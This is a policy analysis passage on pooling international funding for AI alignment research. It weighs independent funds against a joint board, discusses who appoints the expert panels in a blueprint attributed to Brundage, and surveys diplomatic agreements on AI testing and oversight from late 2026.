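Separate national programs can make different mistakes. Suppose four countries each run a fund, and each fund has a 30 percent chance of backing a workable but unpopular agenda. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A single joint board would have to be an exceptionally good judge to do as well. But if the four funds consult the same experts and always reach the same verdict, the chance is only 30 percent, and the countries gain nothing by running separate funds.

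Separate funds can also be too small to start an expensive agenda. Data centers, which account for most of the blueprint's budget, are an even stronger reason to pool money. Brundage adds that the best safety researcher now helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable AI.

A pooled effort can get most of these benefits without making all its choices in one place. Its members could share computing power, security and results while several directors or panels controlled separate budgets. The blueprint has several directors, but one research director would appoint all the expert panels. Members of the board that audits the mission would also propose their own successors. One school of thought could therefore dominate for years. Letting different groups of members appoint different panels would reduce that risk.

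Brundage's own plan is more exposed to a shared mistake. The participants would agree on one way to take AI far beyond human intelligence, and their project would eventually lead all others by a wide margin. He expects that lead to give them time to be careful, but it would also leave no comparable project trying a different approach if theirs was wrong.

### Diplomatic plans in late 2026

Governments discussed AI intensively in late 2026, but mainly testing and oversight. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, and raised the possibility of a new international body. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern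 AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had already planned to press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies.

One agreement, the Kyoto Vision, did concern research, but its priorities are data access, computing and research integrity rather than alignment (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*).

The Paris declaration of 9 November is more useful to a pooled alignment effort. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to common methods for evaluating advanced models and a public repository that could include tests and their results. It doesn't create a research fund, and it asks developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But the UK, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed it and already support the Alignment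 Project, the two countries through their AI safety institutes. They would be natural founders of a larger fund.

Later proposals also focused on rules. The UN secretary-general asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

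*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global limits on AI. A research fund can start with fewer members, as the Alignment Project did, provided the companies with the most capable models give its researchers access to them.
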